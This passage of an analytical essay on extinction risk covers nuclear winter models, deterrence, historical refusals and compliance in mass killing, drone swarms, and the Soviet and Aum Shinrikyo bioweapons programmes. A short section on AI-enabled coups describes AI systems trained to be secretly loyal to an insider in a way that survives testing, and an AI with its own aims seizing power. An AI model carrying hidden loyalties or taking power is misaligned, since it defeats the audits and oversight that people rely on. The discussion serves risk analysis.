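In their 2019 *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.*, the Los Alamos scientists conceded that they had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in cities built mostly of concrete, where collapsed buildings would smother the flames. They reran the simulation with more fuel. At 40 kilograms per square metre the soot roughly doubled, and at 720 kilograms it rose only about sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. They also said they had counted all the burned fuel as soot, which they estimated overstated the amount by a factor of 10 to 100. They agreed that the moisture missing from their simulation needed more research.

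This is good evidence about the quantity of soot but weaker evidence about its height, since a fire in dry air that never becomes a firestorm is a poor guide to how high a firestorm would carry its smoke. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) reported different results with the same set of models, depending on the fires. If each fire burned 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the soot soon washed out and had no effect on the global climate. If it burned 160 kilograms and the fires resembled the great firestorms of the past, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. Even then, the soot blocked sunlight for only about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

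Real fires don't settle the question. Smoke from the firestorm in Hamburg in 1943 reached an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres, close to the height Mills assumed for soot. But the fire in Nagasaki covered only a quarter of the area of the one in Hiroshima, perhaps because there was less to burn and hills shielded part of the city. The National Academies estimate that about a quarter of the smoke particles from the Australian fires reached the stratosphere, with a margin of error almost as large as the estimate. They also note that black carbon, the part of smoke that heats up most, made up about 2.5 per cent of the Australian smoke. Some simulations of nuclear war assume pure black carbon, which would rise faster and stay up longer.

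The Los Alamos result is somewhat reassuring about a war between India and Pakistan, but we can infer much less from it about a war between the superpowers. The 4,400 warheads in the full-scale case have nearly 300 times the explosive power of the hundred bombs that Los Alamos simulated. Even if only a tenth of the assumed 150 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, the effect would be close to Xia's 16-million-tonne case, in which more than 900 million people have no food.

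The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the number of deaths. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to their effects on harvests, and that it is especially large for fires and human behaviour. The committee judged the existing modelling insufficient and called for comparisons between several models. It also thought that many earlier studies had assumed far too many warheads. Its largest scenario has 2,000, because it expects a state to fire about half of its stockpile and keep the rest in reserve.

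The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine–Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a more recent simulation, run with a British climate model, that found severe disruption even after a small war. This helps to answer Jehn's complaint that too many results rest on the same few simulations, but the evidence about the fires is still weak. Jehn reports that published views on nuclear winter still range from impossible to guaranteed, and that outsiders cannot easily get the Los Alamos data and code to check them.

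The United Nations has set up a 21-member scientific panel to examine the effects of nuclear war, its first broad study of the subject since 1988 (*Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel*). The panel met in Geneva in September 2026 but has not yet reported. Its chair, Ana María Cetto, expects to publish in 2027 (Pugwash, *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"*, 2026).

### Would anyone survive?

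Xia's worst case is near the pessimistic end of the dispute. The countries in the study had 6.7 billion people in 2010. If 5.3 billion of them starved and the explosions killed another 360 million, about a billion would still be alive after two years. Those deaths would be a worse catastrophe than any on record, and far beyond Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation. But Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could revive the species, and a billion is hundreds of thousands of times as many. His team at RAND also concluded that nuclear war would probably not cause extinction.

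Many of the survivors would be in the southern hemisphere. All of the National Academies' scenarios take place in the north, and slightly less smoke reaches the south. Once trade stops, Australians get about half their calories from wheat, and in Xia's simulations Australian wheat yields fall only a little or rise. New Zealand also does better than most countries. Australia and New Zealand together have more than 30 million people.

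Food stores would help small groups much more than large ones. Jehn cites an estimate that the world holds about nine months' worth of food for its eight billion people. Ten million survivors would need less than 2 per cent of it to last ten years, though some would spoil and starving people would eat much of it first. People could also eat seaweed, plant hardier crops closer to the equator, or grow protein from microbes in tanks. Jehn argues that nothing in physics or current technology would prevent humanity from producing enough food in a nuclear winter, but getting people to cooperate and trade would be the hard part.

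The larger arsenals of 1986 change this less than their size suggests. Once smoke blocks most of the sunlight, more smoke makes less and less difference, so six times as many warheads would not make the winter six times as severe.

Some people who study nuclear war take a much darker view. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki and is a deputy chair of the UN panel, hopes to show through science that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). The best argument for this view is that famine would be only the first of the survivors' problems. Countries that escaped the bombs would lose imported fuel and medicines, and Australia and New Zealand would probably receive many hungry refugees. Shortages of fertiliser and pesticides could cut harvests by up to 70 per cent,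 and part of this loss would add to the losses from cold. Frozen ground would burst water pipes across much of the northern hemisphere. One study that Jehn cites predicts a mass extinction of other species. Most climate simulations stop after 15 or 20 years, so nobody knows much about the decades after that.

A new disease after a nuclear war would also affect people who were already hungry and short of doctors. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks pathogens are most likely to contribute to extinction in combination with other disasters, and a nuclear war could be one of them.

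These are good reasons to expect the number of survivors to keep falling after the second year, but they don't explain how it would fall from a billion to almost none, on every continent and island, including places that could still grow food. On present evidence, a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, though a second disaster soon afterwards would be much more dangerous than the same disaster today.

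The worst case is also beyond, or very nearly beyond, any one state's present arsenal. It involves 4,400 warheads, which equals Russia's entire military stockpile and exceeds America's. One government could start such a war, but its enemy would have to detonate many of the warheads. The limit on anyone's ability to destroy humanity therefore seems to have held throughout the nuclear age, although by 1986 a nuclear war might have starved billions of people.

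### Deterrence without the limit

Retaliation needs very few survivors, which weakens nuclear deterrence as an example of the strong reading, even though it looks like the best one. The crew of one missile submarine could retaliate for a country in which everyone else was dead. As long as a few such crews survive, deterrence does not depend on whether the attacker could also kill everyone in uninvolved countries.

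An attacker could escape deterrence without coming near to causing extinction if it destroyed its rival's weapons in a first strike. This would be extremely hard, for much the same reason that killing everyone is hard, because the result depends on what the attacker misses. The United States has about 1,770 warheads on missiles or at bomber bases. Destroying 95 per cent of them would leave nearly 90, and destroying 99 per cent would still leave about 18. In Xia's smallest war scenario, a hundred bombs of only 15 kilotons kill 27 million people directly. The attacker would also have to worry about Britain and France, which have another 400 deployed warheads between them. Only an actor able to disarm or kill all its rivals at once could ignore retaliation altogether.

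The nearest thing to such an actor was the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the bomb. It did not attack the Soviet Union. A defender of the strong reading can say that the Americans still feared retaliation, because they had few bombs and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. But they would have had just as much reason to fear that army if they had also possessed a separate means of killing the whole human race.

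Nuclear winter may add a restraint that doesn't depend on retaliation. In Xia's simulation of a full-scale war, food supplies in both the United States and Russia fall by about 99 per cent. A country that burned enough cities to cause such a winter would starve even if the enemy never fired back. The same kind of blowback made the cobalt bomb unattractive. Fear of nuclear winter would do less to discourage a strike on missile silos, most of which are in thinly populated areas with little to burn. The restraint also depends on leaders believing the forecasts, and a leader who trusts the Los Alamos simulations has less to fear.

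It is hard to say whether a disarming strike is becoming easier. Larger stockpiles make one harder, and the number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth straight year, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). China has only 34 warheads deployed, but its stockpile is growing, and the US Defense Department expects it to have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Washington and Moscow had already stopped publishing the data it required, so each now knows less about what the other could do. The 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI also describes growing uncertainty about how far states are building AI into the systems that command nuclear forces.

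The evidence that deterrence kept the peace is that the great powers fought two world wars in the thirty years before 1945 and have not fought one since. The Soviet Union and the United States spent four decades as enemies and armed opposite sides in several wars, but never fought each other openly on a large scale. Fear of nuclear retaliation probably played some part in that.

However, the record is too short to show that deterrence is safe. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, the world would have had a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. Deterrence also works only on people who are deciding whether to attack. It cannot stop a false alarm, and it can make one more dangerous, because a government that fears losing its missiles in a first strike has a reason to keep them ready to launch within minutes. Its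 leader may then have too little time to judge a warning correctly. In the near misses of 1962 and 1983, a good deal depended on which officers were on duty.

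## Orders that other people had to carry out

The officers on duty in 1962 and 1983 could make a difference because no leader can fight a nuclear war alone. Somebody has to watch the sensors, pass on the order and turn the keys. The need for help is one of the four obstacles facing anyone who wants to kill everybody, and it may be the biggest for a head of state, who already has money and weapons.

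### Hitler's order of 19 March 1945

By March 1945 Germany was the kind of state Szilard would imagine five years later, a losing power whose leader had little left to protect. Albert Speer, the minister of armaments, told Hitler in a memorandum that the economy could last only another four to eight weeks, and urged him to do everything possible to help the population survive. Hitler replied that there was no need to worry about what Germans needed to survive, because "the future belongs entirely to the strong people of the East". The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall* quotes this reply from Gitta Sereny's biography of Speer.

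On 19 March Hitler ordered his subordinates to destroy all the country's transport, industrial and supply facilities that might help the Allies, before they could capture them, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Hitler's "Nero Order"*. The army had to destroy railways, bridges and communications, and the Nazi Party's regional chiefs had to destroy factories and supplies. The order became known as the Nero order, after the Roman emperor whom legend blames for burning Rome.

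Ulrich Schlie, a professor at the University of Bonn, attributes the order to fanaticism, a loss of reality and Hitler's habit of equating his own fate with that of the German people (CASSIS's *Prof. Dr. Ulrich Schlie on Hitler's "Nero Order" of 19 March 1945*, 2025). Many Germans would have starved in a country without bridges, power stations or food stores, though Hitler didn't tell anyone to kill them. Kahn's argument that contented powers would never build a doomsday machine doesn't cover a ruler who, like Hitler, has stopped caring whether his own people live.

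Most of the destruction never happened. Speer protested in a letter on 29 March, and at about the same time persuaded Hitler to put him in charge of carrying out the order. *Nazi Minister to Quash Hitler's "Nero Order"*, on the popular history site WW2Days, says he then urged generals and party officials to evade it. His ministry also let factory managers disable their plants, for instance by removing essential parts, instead of blowing them up. The introduction to the order in German History in Documents and Images' *Volume 7. Nazi Germany, 1933-1945* notes that because the ministry had to implement such measures, it could also do much to block them, together with the army and the civil administration.

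Historians now trust Speer's account much less than his judges did. He told the story at Nuremberg while on trial for his life, and the letter of 29 March was an exhibit in his defence, as the references in German History in Documents and Images' *Hitlers „Verbrannte Erde“ Befehl* show. The judges counted his sabotage of the order in his favour. They sentenced him to twenty years in prison and twelve other defendants to death. In 2003 the historian Heinrich Schwendemann drew attention to another memorandum, dated 18 March 1945, in which Speer had urged Hitler to mass troops on the Rhine and the Oder for a last stand. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Speer was working only to spare the population.

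Speer also had a lot of help from factory owners, mayors and many party officials, who needed little persuading because they expected to go on living in the towns Hitler wanted them to ruin. If Speer exaggerated his own part, the need for other people's cooperation looks like a more reliable obstacle to destruction, because it did not depend on one brave minister. But WW2Days also points out that Germany lacked the resources to carry out the order. Some bridges and factories probably survived because nobody had the explosives or the time. And German troops did blow up many bridges that spring, because they could see a military reason to do so.

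### Arkhipov and Petrov

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had heard nothing from Moscow for days, their batteries were running down and the air was stifling. Vadim Orlov, a signals officer on board, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, happened to be on board and calmed Savitsky down, and the submarine surfaced. Other officers from the flotilla have doubted that Savitsky came so close to firing.

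On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet early warning centre when its new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would start with far more than five missiles. Ground radar had also picked up nothing. He was right, as sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning, but he later said he had been far from certain.

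Neither Arkhipov nor Petrov refused an order, though people often remember both men for refusing to start a nuclear war. Nobody in Moscow had told B-59's crew to fire. Petrov had no missiles to launch, and if he had passed on the warning, other people would still have had to decide how to respond. Each man stopped a mistake from going further, a captain's in Arkhipov's case and a computer's in Petrov's. Their actions are good evidence that people can prevent an accidental war, but much weaker evidence about whether officers would disobey a leader who deliberately ordered an attack.

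People also need time to doubt. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the events of the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to change his captain's mind. They quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations and believed that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

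### Killings that found enough hands

The main evidence against relying on refusal comes from genocides. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of just under 500 men, many of them middle-aged workers from Hamburg too old for the army. Between July 1942 and November 1943, the battalion shot at least 38,000 Jews in occupied Poland and forced at least 45,000 more onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka. Browning relied mostly on what 210 of the men told prosecutors in the 1960s.

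Their first massacre was in the village of Józefów on 13 July 1942. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was visibly upset when he told them that they had to shoot the women, children and old people. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. Others asked to stop once the shooting had begun, or slipped away, but by the evening the battalion had killed about 1,500 people. Browning estimates that between 10 and 20 per cent of the men never became killers. Those who refused faced some mockery but no serious punishment. He notes that in decades of post-war trials, no defence lawyer documented a case of anyone suffering dire punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

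Browning explains the killing mainly by conformity, deference to authority and the brutalising effect of the war. Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and blamed a hatred of Jews that he thought was peculiar to German culture. If Goldhagen is right, a leader needs a population that deeply hates the victims, whereas Browning's explanation implies that a leader could use most groups of men. Rwanda suggests that willing killers were at least not unique to Germany. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated in 2004 that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the 1994 genocide there.

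Refusal is more likely to stop an order that must pass through several people in turn than one given to a large group of interchangeable people. A single refusal can therefore matter far more on a submarine than in a firing squad. Trapp had hundreds of men and needed only some of them. If 15 per cent of 500 men refuse, the remaining 425 are more than enough. But if an order has to pass through ten people, any of whom can stop it, and each has an independent 15 per cent chance of refusing, it gets through only 0.85<sup>10</sup> of the time, or about 20 per cent. Real protection would usually be weaker, because people copy each other and a superior can replace someone who refuses.

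People's willingness to kill also depends on who the victims are. Battalion 101 killed strangers whom the German state had spent a decade teaching people to despise. Anybody recruiting for human extinction would be asking people to kill their own children, and far more than 20 per cent would presumably refuse. Browning's evidence that refusal gives little protection to a hated minority therefore doesn't show that a leader could find enough people to kill everyone.

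A leader could avoid refusals by not telling workers what their work was for. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had about 130,000 workers at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making.

### Fewer people at the scene

Some methods of killing need far fewer people than others. The table compares the number of people who did the killing with the number of victims.

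| Killing | People doing it | Deaths | Deaths per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1994 | 175,000–210,000 | 500,000–800,000 | 2–5 |
| Shootings by Battalion 101, 1942–1943 | under 500 | at least 38,000 | about 80 |
| Treblinka, 1942–1943 | about 115–185 camp staff and guards | 800,000–925,000 | 4,000–8,000 |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | 12 airmen | 70,000–140,000 | 6,000–12,000 |

Treblinka also depended on people the figures leave out: railway workers, units like Battalion 101 that emptied the ghettos, and Jewish prisoners whom the guards forced to do much of the labour. But people far from the killing often don't know about it, or can tell themselves that they aren't responsible. The Nazis began using gas partly because shooting women and children distressed the shooters. After Józefów, the battalion's superiors also reduced the strain on its men by using them more for rounding people up and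 leaving much of the shooting to auxiliaries.

So the number of people needed to carry out orders was falling long before AI. In the American missile force, two officers underground oversee ten missiles, though a second crew must normally also turn its keys to launch them.

The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985 (David Hoffman, *The Dead Hand*, 2009). Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation. In a crisis they could switch on Perimeter, which would check sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and test its links to the military command. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to retaliate would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast the firing order to the surviving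 nuclear missiles.

Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version, similar in logic to Kahn's doomsday machine, but they rejected it and kept a handful of officers in the bunker. Those officers would have had to decide whether to launch when they had every reason to think that their families were dead. But Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the design, argued that it made war by mistake less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain had less need to launch on a doubtful warning.

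An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks its targets without a person approving each attack, so it could replace even the soldier who pulls the trigger. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that today's autocracies depend on people to carry out their orders, and that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". Autocracies with powerful enough AI, he argues, would not be held back by those limits. Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company that supplies American defence and intelligence agencies. He does not want to ban autonomous weapons, because he thinks democracies may need them. He mainly fears that with too few "fingers on the button", one person or a handful could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He imagines millions or billions of drones that could defeat any other military or follow every citizen of a country.

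MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that such an army, with one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on earth, could fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. They allow each drone a space of 4 × 4 × 2 centimetres and count ten billion drones to be on the safe side, but they mistakenly give that space as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. Ten billion drones would therefore fill 320,000 cubic metres, more than the 260,000 or so in the hangar they use as an example. Their rough conclusion still holds, because one drone for each of the eight billion people alive would take up 256,000 cubic metres and only just fit, with no gaps between them.

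But storage is the easiest part of killing everyone this way. If factories made ten million of these drones a year, making eight billion would take 800 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to speed up industry enormously. In one of their examples, automated factories build more factories, and output doubles about every two and a half years. Starting from ten million a year, making eight billion drones would then take about twenty years. They think doubling times of months are also plausible, and doubling every six months would shorten this to about five years.

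The drones would then have to find people. A machine the size of a beetle has a tiny battery, so something larger would have to carry it close to its target, and people spend much of their lives behind walls and closed windows. Even a low failure rate would leave millions of people alive. The attacker could send more drones, but by then the survivors would know what was happening. The estimate does show that the number of soldiers willing to kill may stop being a constraint, although reaching everyone would still be extremely hard.

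### Taking over a state without an army

A small group could escape its dependence on other people without killing everyone, and could start by taking over a government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power without the broad support that coups have needed until now. In August 1991, for example, the leaders of the coup in Moscow included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because KGB commandos would not storm the Russian parliament.

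Davidson and colleagues describe several ways in which this protection could fail. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone inside an AI company could train a system to be secretly loyal to them, and if that loyalty survived testing, the armed forces could buy the system without knowing about it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into military networks.

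They also suggest remedies, such as independent audits for secret loyalties and training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. AI systems that replace soldiers could therefore still refuse orders, if their builders wanted them to. If ten people each have an independent 15 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 80 per cent. Ten copies of the same AI model, each with the same 15 per cent chance, would probably all make the same choice, so the chance that any of them refuses would be closer to 15 per cent. Good training could raise that figure a lot, perhaps well above what any group of people would achieve, but whoever controls the training could also reduce it to zero in every copy at once.

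According to a comment under the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups*, anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because they could not easily use other people to control it at the same time. If the AI had aims of its own, it could then take power for itself. This ought to discourage a careful plotter, but people who attempt coups already accept a high risk of prison or death.

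### What the machines would still need

An army of machines would still depend on people. Drones need batteries, spare parts and repairs, and the AI that directs them needs data centres with power and cooling. For now, people do most of the work of providing these. Once those workers understood what their employer was doing, they could strike or sabotage the machines.

An attacker's dependence on workers is a poor defence against a sudden massacre but a much better one against extinction, which would take longer. A swarm that had already left the factory with full batteries would need no further help for its first attack, and the workers who built it might have believed, perhaps correctly at the time, that it was for defence. Hunting survivors across every continent would take years, and the attacker would need workers to keep mines, factories and power stations running throughout.

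The attacker would also have to guard the command system. If only three people could give the drones orders, an enemy could take over the whole force by bribing, kidnapping or impersonating those three, or by breaking into one network. An army of a million human soldiers is harder to take over that quickly.

Amodei takes little comfort in the likelihood that rival states would have such weapons too. He thinks only a country with comparably powerful AI could match an attacker's drones, and that the leading country might keep extending its lead by using each generation of AI to build the next. He is also not confident that nuclear deterrence would hold against such a country, since its AI might find ways to track missile submarines or manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, though he admits this may not be feasible.

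MacAskill and Moorhouse add that building and operating a swarm of drones is currently much cheaper than defending against one. That is a reason to worry about surprise attacks, but it also gives a victim's surviving allies a cheap way to retaliate. Rivals would make it harder for anyone to conquer the world, but they could do little for people whose own government turned its machines on them. Amodei similarly says that even a stable balance between several AI powers could leave each of them free to repress its own population.

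### What governments have agreed

The clearest official statement on the subject came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that the Chinese government's summary contained a similar statement. The statement sets out a principle, but it doesn't define control or provide for inspections. Perimeter might well satisfy it, since the officers in the bunker make the final decision.

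Military AI in general has had less attention. When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, he called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while President Donald Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times' *'Under human control'*, 2026). But they agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

They met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which leaves the scope unclear. A rule about all decisions would forbid a drone to choose its own target, but a rule about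 major actions might allow it if a person had approved the operation. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Even a strict version would leave a large gap, because these statements are meant to stop a machine from starting a war by itself, and having one person in control is enough for that. A president who personally ordered a swarm of a million drones to attack would have kept a human in control. Germans were protected in 1945 because Hitler needed the help of thousands of people, and neither statement requires a leader to need anyone's help. Amodei suggests that governments may have to create such a requirement deliberately, for example by giving branches other than the executive a direct role in overseeing autonomous weapons.

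## Two biological weapons programmes: the Soviet state and Aum Shinrikyo

The Soviet Union had no trouble finding people to help it make biological weapons. Its programme employed 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the main history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. None of them defected to the West until 1989. The Soviet state had enormous means, but nobody has found evidence that its leaders wanted to kill everyone. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came much closer to wanting that. It spent years working on germs and toxins but apparently never killed anyone with them.

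### The largest programme on record

The Soviet programme began in 1928 and continued at least into the 1990s. It was the largest and most sophisticated of any country's, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the same book. Russians had good reason to take disease seriously, because it caused more casualties than weapons did in the wars they fought between 1904 and 1921 (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*).

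At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. A few months later it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, and the programme became illegal when the treaty took effect in 1975. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. By 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 agents and ways of delivering them. Its reserve factories could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order to prepare for a major war.

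Officials kept the biological programme more secret than the nuclear one because biological weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, were illegal. Many of the scientists worked for Biopreparat, an organisation with a civilian cover. Hoffman (2010) published internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated the cover-up while the United States and Britain were protesting. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme but denied it existed. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted it in 1992, but the Russian government now says there was never an offensive programme. Three military laboratories are still closed to outsiders, so nobody abroad can be sure that the work has stopped.

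The programme expanded for ordinary reasons. By the late 1960s it was producing so little that the military command considered ending it, and many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, helped rescue it. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov apparently saw weapons as the quickest way to get money for it. The Party would pay nothing for ten new medicines, he reportedly said, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but several former weapons scientists told him and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological warfare.

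Soviet officials also told their scientists that the Americans were still making biological weapons, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. American agencies had encouraged this belief by sending false messages through a double agent. According to FAS's summary, the messages may have helped drive the Soviet programme, but Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that they made no difference to the decision.

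Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish who the weapons were meant for. But wanting research money, fearing the Americans or hoping for an advantage in war is very different from wanting to kill everyone.

The Soviet Union probably couldn't have caused human extinction with its biological weapons. They could not reach the United States, apart from Alaska, and it never completed a missile to carry them. In 1990 its stockpile still consisted of natural strains, although its scientists had spent nearly two decades trying to make more dangerous ones. Natural smallpox, one of the diseases in the programme, kills about 30 per cent of the people who catch it. If all of the roughly 5.3 billion people alive in 1990 had caught it, about 3.7 billion would have survived.

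### Sverdlovsk and other accidents

The programme's best-documented victims were Soviet citizens. In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. Workers at a military plant in the city had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and the plant then ran for several hours without a replacement. The outbreak is also a good example of how well a state can hide such an accident. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

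After early reports of the outbreak, American intelligence agencies went back over their satellite images and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. Proof came fifteen years after the outbreak, in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), for which the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and Russian and American colleagues worked out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the plant to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, animals had died along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak.

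The exact death toll is unknown. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the official count of 66 deaths among 96 cases, witnesses' estimates of about 105 deaths, and one claim of as many as a thousand. Even the highest figure is less than 0.1 per cent of Sverdlovsk's population of about 1.2 million. A deliberate attack could have killed far more people than this leak did, but anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another, so people outside the strip were safe. In the formula for survivors, *N*(1 − *rf*), the share of people the disease reached (*r*) was very low, though the share of those it killed (*f*) was high.

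A contagious disease can have a much higher *r*, but it can also infect the people who made it. In 1937 the deputy director of the main Soviet institute caught plague during an experiment and travelled to Moscow before he had symptoms. He infected two people there, and all three died. The government moved the institute to an island. Zilinskas also describes a 1972 escape of smallpox from the Aral Sea test site, in which a scientist on a passing research ship caught the disease and infected 11 people, five of whom died. Other accounts date this outbreak to 1971 and report three deaths. Both outbreaks soon ended, but the Soviet authorities could not count on that in a war.

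### Why the weapons stayed in storage

The military archives are closed, so the best evidence about Soviet plans comes from scientists who picked up some of the army's thinking from military colleagues. None of them had a high enough security clearance to know the plans, so what they told Leitenberg and Zilinskas was educated guesswork. Zilinskas added his own reasoning about five kinds of war, from a full nuclear exchange to a local conflict.

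The risk of blowback is clearest in the case of China, which many of the scientists thought was the most likely target because its army could draw on such a large population. But China shared a long land border with the Soviet Union, and a contagious disease could easily have spread to other neighbouring countries, where fewer people were vaccinated. Zilinskas concludes that Soviet planners would have had to choose an agent that did not spread between people. This would have made the weapon safer for the Soviet Union, but also much less able to kill everyone.

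Almost everyone in the Soviet Union was vaccinated against smallpox, which offered some protection if a smallpox weapon spread back home. However, a disease that could get past an enemy's vaccines might get past Soviet ones too. To be safe, the government would have needed a new vaccine and a way to give it to nearly 300 million people without anyone abroad noticing.

Fear of nuclear retaliation was another restraint. Zilinskas expects that in a war with only limited use of nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have aimed lethal biological weapons at military bases far from cities, to reduce the risk of nuclear escalation. In a purely conventional war, it probably would not have used them unless it was losing. Many generals also thought nuclear weapons were more effective. A nuclear explosion destroys its target at once, whereas an epidemic takes days or weeks and may spread elsewhere.

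The Soviet leaders would have had to fear NATO's missiles and their own germs even if they had been able to kill everyone, so none of these restraints depended on their inability to do so.

One of the possible uses even counts against the strong reading, which holds that the prospect of survivors restrains an aggressor. Around 1970, Soviet planners expected a full nuclear war to leave their country much worse off than the United States. Zilinskas suggests that they might therefore have used contagious diseases against American survivors to stop the United States from recovering first. The early Mongols reasoned the same way when they killed people who might otherwise rebuild. The Soviet Union had no way to deliver such an attack, and nobody has found an order to prepare one. But a government that had already suffered nuclear retaliation would have had little left to fear from using germs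 as well.

Secrecy also prevented the weapons from serving as a deterrent, because the Soviet Union could not threaten anyone with a programme that it claimed not to have. Szilard's losing government, by contrast, could have saved itself by announcing that it would kill everyone if its enemies came closer.

### Aum Shinrikyo

In the mid-1980s Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo that grew into Aum Shinrikyo. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara at first taught that his followers could prevent an apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have come after the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

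Asahara was willing to see billions of people die, but it isn't clear that Aum planned to kill everyone outside the cult by itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it hoped to wipe out all outsiders, while Kallenborn and Ackerman describe its aim as starting an apocalyptic war, in which other people's armies would presumably have done most of the killing.

Aum Shinrikyo's leader also had money and educated followers. Members gave the cult hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (CTC Sentinel, 2026). Seiichi Endo, who led its biological work, had a degree in veterinary medicine and had gone on to study viruses at doctoral level. Another senior member was a medical doctor. But the cult spent part of its effort on fantasies. Members went to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine,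 and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium.

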